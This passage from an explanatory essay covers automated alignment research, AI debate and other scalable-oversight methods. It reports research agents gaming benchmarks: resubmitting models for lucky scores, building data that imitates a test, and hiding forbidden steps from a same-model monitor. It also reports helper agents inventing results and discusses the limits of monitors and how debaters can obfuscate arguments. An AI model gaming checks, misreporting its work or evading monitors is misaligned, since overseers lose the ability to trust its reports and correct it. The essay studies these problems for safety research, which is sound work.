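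The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points (a made-up number), the best one would appear, on average, about 8 points better than it really was. Some effect of this kind is unavoidable.

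People with the same tools and as many attempts would surely have done better, but they would have cost much more. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, plus the computing power for training. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine them.

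After the April study, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the real question was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions. He thought proposing directions had been people's only meaningful role in the experiment. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

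The agents still relied on human ideas. Both groups read the same published research before they started, and mostly used it. 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy were versions of one published technique. In a single run without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from about 29% to 21%. People also decided which failures to study and how to measure them, which may be the most important choice of direction.

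The agents could produce more original methods when the researchers required it. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, and these methods scored as well as or better than the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### Training a successor

Chen and colleagues also tested an early version of the plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls this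 roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

That comparison needs care because the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 worked to improve results on the same kind of Petri test that provided the final score. The test also covered only the ten chosen failures, while Anthropic's normal training has to deal with much more. The researchers don't know whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

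The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capabilities index, so the result provides little evidence about supervision across a large gap. A good score also doesn't rule out scheming, since a scheming model might have recognised the test.

### Cheating, and the share of it that monitors catch

Because of the tricks in the April study, Chen and colleagues had their agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which made it harder to work out the answers to the test. Opus 4.8 later reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts fit more than one description. Only one of the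 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure.

These precautions seem to have worked fairly well, but 2.4% is only the share that the monitor caught. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. The researchers add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tests how well AI monitors find cheating in the records of research agents, cites evidence that existing tests may overrate these monitors. Those tests mostly use short records and a narrow range of tricks, while a research agent may work for days.

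The code for both Anthropic studies is public, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. Other groups have begun to build on the studies. *ReSI* (2026), for example, uses automated experiments to develop safety training suited to a particular model's weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover little of alignment. The August report now has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which omits the word "reliably". The revised text also drops a claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That change was sensible because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

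The same approach can't be used on failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. It would also be much slower for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents that each take half an hour to train a model can try 150 methods in a weekend. If each attempt took three days, the same five agents would need three months.

### When nobody supplies a score

The same model that beat 28 researchers on benchmarks did badly at research with no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer matches what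 the model expects.

Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in far more detail than an ordinary reviewer. Ordinary review would also have been a weak test, because when the conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

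The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical help they needed was with a bug in the software that ran them. This was better than expected, as 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck in an endless series of errors. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

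The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first ideas, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent spent even half of its model budget.

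AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something else. Kirgis and colleagues think this might mean AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it, in which case the judges could be used to train better researchers. But they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewers also listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

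Surprisingly, there was no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The only problem in these two cases was that honest agents did poor research.

Nguyen could easily spot the bad inference because he had worked on the question himself. The same mistake would be more serious in a safety assessment. An agent that concludes from six failed detectors that no detector can exist might also conclude from several failed searches for a hidden goal that the model has none. No agent in these experiments had to make such an assessment, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

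Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the software was to blame, they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset but otherwise made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its $3,000 with nearly 100 hours left. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, which the company had deliberately limited in its ability to do AI research. A better model might well do better, particularly since Opus 4.8 had done worse in trial runs without extended reasoning.

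Even the rejected papers had some value. For example, the agent studying personas found that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned. The authors thought this was potentially interesting, and it bears on the unresolved question of what causes emergent misalignment.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and concluded that they work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching a telecoms company's support tickets, found that agents were very good at tuning a system's details but lacked human-like intuition or creativity. According to Clubic, Najoung Kim of Boston University, who studies automated research, is also cautious about whether AI can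 do truly open-ended research.

Agents can do some work without a score, but they then have to judge for themselves which of their ideas worked, and Kirgis and colleagues found them weakest at this. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many ideas that take few resources to test can make up for a lack of research taste. It apparently did on their task, where the agents could do this because they had a score to show which ideas had worked.

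### A research intern who needs help

Companies mostly have people and agents work together. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day. Agents had become so good at fixing technical problems that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers.

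These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, not how much faster its research goes. The same is true of Anthropic's figure, reported by Clubic, that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI says research probably won't speed up as much as its measures suggest, because the parts that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a small correction or a rescue, so this doesn't show how much of the work people did. It does mean that success on these tasks often depended on someone who could see that the agent needed help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are probably the ones where it would be most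 useful to know how well the agents did.

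## Ways to check research that the checker could not have done

Someone who can't judge a piece of research as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it. Most methods of scalable oversight, which let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, rely on this. Other proposals aim to make AI systems trustworthy on work that nobody checks, or to have a computer do the checking.

### Splitting a question into parts

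The simplest method is to break a question into smaller ones until a person can answer each one, then combine the answers. A manager who can't tell whether a large program works might be able to tell whether each function matches its description.

Some questions don't get much easier when people split them into parts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that one part of a safety assessment might be to judge how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts could disagree about that. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

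Combining the answers can also be hard. Most existing methods use simple logic, such as accepting the whole if every part is correct, but in a safety assessment the answers are probabilities, and many depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have much less to read, but the score rewards predicting all the original conclusions, including any wrong ones.

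A big question may also have millions of parts, far more than anyone can check. Debate is a way to choose which parts to check.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to compete in a zero-sum debate before a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

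For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count them. Bob asks how many there are in each half of the range. Alice's two answers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. They keep splitting the half he points to in the same way. After at most 20 splits, only one number is left, say 91, which Alice has had to call prime. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had nothing to point to.

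The judge has checked some additions and one number instead of a million numbers. Irving and colleagues proved that debate works for PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge looking at one proposed answer can settle only problems whose answers are quick to check. But the proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates with human judges.

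"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and each revealed three pixels to the judge, a neural network. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible lies. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, though, and arguments about research contain few facts that a judge can safely accept without checking.

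### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which half Alice was lying about, so he must have been able to count the primes himself. A real debater will often know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as saying something ambiguous and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Their rules for AI debaters let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, whose answers can't depend on which part of the argument was debated next.

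"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" describes a problem that remained unsolved in debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A dishonest debater can make an argument that the honest debater knows is wrong but can't find the flaw in. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which.

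Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could see that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could build one by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer was wrong. With enough of these claims, at least one was probably false, but the debater didn't know which.

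A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones are often long too. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. So finding nothing wrong is very little evidence that the argument is sound.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a version of debate in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses far more. But the debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning which is short for an AI can become far too long to write out in that form.

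### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a different form of debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that part until it reaches a question a person can answer.

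Imagine a version with only one round. Alice's argument has 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives every part a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that 99% is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.01 if the part is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice gains nothing from her bad argument, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw. In the full version, she also gets a higher reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, and Bob can make estimates good enough that lying doesn't benefit her on average.

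Bob can use the same trick against a good argument. Suppose all 100 parts are true, and Bob claims that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. He is wrong by only one percentage point about each part, yet he has denied the conclusion. Alice gains just 0.01 by correcting him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use a stable argument, meaning one in which

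chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any part,

where ρ (rho) is a reasonably small number. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion. They compare this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies did, ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study changes the conclusion with a probability of at most 4%.

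The method therefore works better for conclusions supported by many pieces of evidence than for long proofs. If Alice is right but has only a fragile argument, she loses. That is safer than letting her win with a false argument, but it doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano described, which was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium, in which her strategy is close to her best given that Bob will respond as well as he can. People could tell from her average score whether training had worked, without knowing the right answers themselves. The theorem could contribute to an asymptotic guarantee that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data.

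But someone relying on the guarantee would need several things to be true:

- Alice has a stable argument for nearly every question and knows the answer to each part of it.
- The human judge gives the right answers to the smallest questions.
- Training actually reaches the equilibrium.
- The questions in training are similar to the ones that people will ask later.

Human judges share biases, which would break the second assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. On the third assumption, Resolution's founders admit that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe equilibrium. They hope that research on how networks learn will show which equilibria training reaches.

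Enough training may also require more computation than anyone has. The proof's upper bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is 2³⁰, or more than a billion. The computation actually needed might be much lower, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average accuracy across questions, so a system that answered 99.9% of them correctly could still be wrong about whether it was safe to deploy its successor.

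### Debates with real judges

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Early experiments with human judges gave conflicting results on whether debate helps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two that used the same questions about short stories. In the one where debate helped, the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, and couldn't read any of the story.

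Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the worry about prior beliefs. Across all their human experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the subject. They chose between two statements, then chose again after reading either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or an argument from a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, for one answer, right or wrong.

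| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, using a weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did. But guessing would have given 50%, so 58% is far too low for a safety decision. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 also just missed statistical significance, and results for the other AI judges were mixed. Companies would probably want AI judges for most debates, because people are too slow and expensive.

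In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when AI judges benefit from a critic. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said.

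Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer bad answers. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate and would be cheaper. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They suggest that companies test whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. A company can do this test for programming because it can run the code, but for a safety assessment it would already need to know the right answers.

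These experiments used finished models, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies that trained models this way. In one, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, it made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Training rewards debaters for exploiting such weaknesses, so a judge that does well against models that haven't been trained through debate may do much worse against models that have.

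### Training on tasks with known answers

Another approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on them to do equally well on tasks that people can't. For example, Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that developers want to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody has a reliable way to score such designs, so developers might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem to need a similar understanding of models. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict their flawed results.

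To trust this approach, developers would need to know that an agent's doing well on the training task means it will also do well on the real one. They could learn this from a good theory of how models generalise, but nobody has one. They also can't measure how well the agent does on the real task, which is why they need this approach. Bowkis and colleagues worry less that an agent will change once it is in use, because developers can keep training it on the work it does.

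The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Claude Opus 4.8's success on benchmarks didn't carry over to open-ended research. The best weak-to-strong method worked much worse on code than on maths, although both tasks had clear right answers. Training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behaviour in ways researchers hadn't expected. Training often carries over to other tasks, but people are bad at predicting how.

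Researchers can simulate supervising work beyond the checker's ability by using tasks that experts can grade and beginners can't, then seeing how well the beginners supervise an agent. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes and code from partway through a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then comparing its next steps with what people did. These tests could show that an approach fails, and success would be somewhat reassuring. But someone knows the answer to every task in these tests, and the lack of such a person might itself cause supervision to fail.

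### Formal proof and the choice of definitions

Delegation works best when a computer can do the checking. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. The person who asked for the proof doesn't need to know how anyone found it.

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. Resolution's founders give the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026, an AI system disproved this. According to Resolution, people developed the system interactively, then let it work by itself on a large set of well-defined problems. This is good evidence that people can delegate a clearly stated problem that they couldn't solve themselves.

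Most problems in alignment research aren't clearly stated. The theorem about prover-estimator debate represents human judgement as a function that gives the right answer to any sufficiently small question. A computer could verify every line of the proof and confirm that the theorem follows from this assumption, but it couldn't check whether a tired reviewer with a hundred more questions to answer behaves anything like that function. Somebody has to compare the function with real people, and a longer or cleverer proof doesn't make that easier.

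Even experts can choose a definition that doesn't do what they want. An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, who are now among the paper's authors, found the error and fixed the definition. Trying to write the proof in Lean would probably have exposed the mistake, but could not have shown which definition captures the idea of a robust argument.

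Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by requiring debaters to prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for everything else. This makes sense because prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments, such as long proofs. The researchers hope, but don't claim to know, that most important questions divide neatly into these two types.

### Resolution's two filters

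Resolution plans to check AI agents' work with both theory and experiment. If an agent proposes a training method, researchers might try to prove that it works under simplified assumptions, then test it on real models. Resolution's founders think this will let a few people supervise many agents, because a bad idea would have to pass two different kinds of check. They say "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

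Checking research with both proofs and experiments helps most when their errors differ, as they often will. A lucky experimental result can't make an invalid proof valid, and an experiment can reveal that a theorem's assumptions don't hold for a real network. But both checks can fail if they use the same bad definition. For example, if researchers define an honest answer as one that a careful judge would accept, a theorem and an experiment might both support a method that trains models to fool careful judges.

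Resolution will have far more resources than earlier theoretical groups. It wants 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, while McAleese counted just 12 people in 2025 at groups devoted to theory or agent foundations. Of its $160 million grant, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It can't have had many results to judge in that time, so the founders' reputations probably mattered a lot. If the early work succeeds, the founders intend to raise at least ten times their original target of $100–150 million.

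In the post announcing the grant, Resolution argues that theory offers more sources of ground truth than trying to raise a score on an experimental measure. This is true for checking whether a proof is valid, but much less true for judging whether the theorem matters, and a larger budget alone won't change that.

The founders say their theories and proofs will be "toy", so even a formal proof should never make anyone too confident to learn from an experiment. They don't think any one of their research directions is highly likely to succeed, and they aren't sure that automation will work in time, even if no AI system is scheming. They also worry that hiring experienced researchers may leave fewer to help found other organisations. Because they don't plan to train beginners, they think people early in their careers may have fewer opportunities.

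I think the strongest objection is that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, as the founders suggest. They say AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Agents could then produce thousands of correct proofs while a few people struggled to decide what was worth proving. Resolution proposes to rely on human experts for these choices at first, and to record them so that models can learn from them. That might work, but it would again mean training models on human judgement that nobody can be sure is right.

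Outsiders have a fairly good way to check whether the plan is working. If Resolution's theorists could predict which debate training runs would end in honest answers, on questions with known answers, someone who couldn't follow the theory could still compare the predictions with the results.
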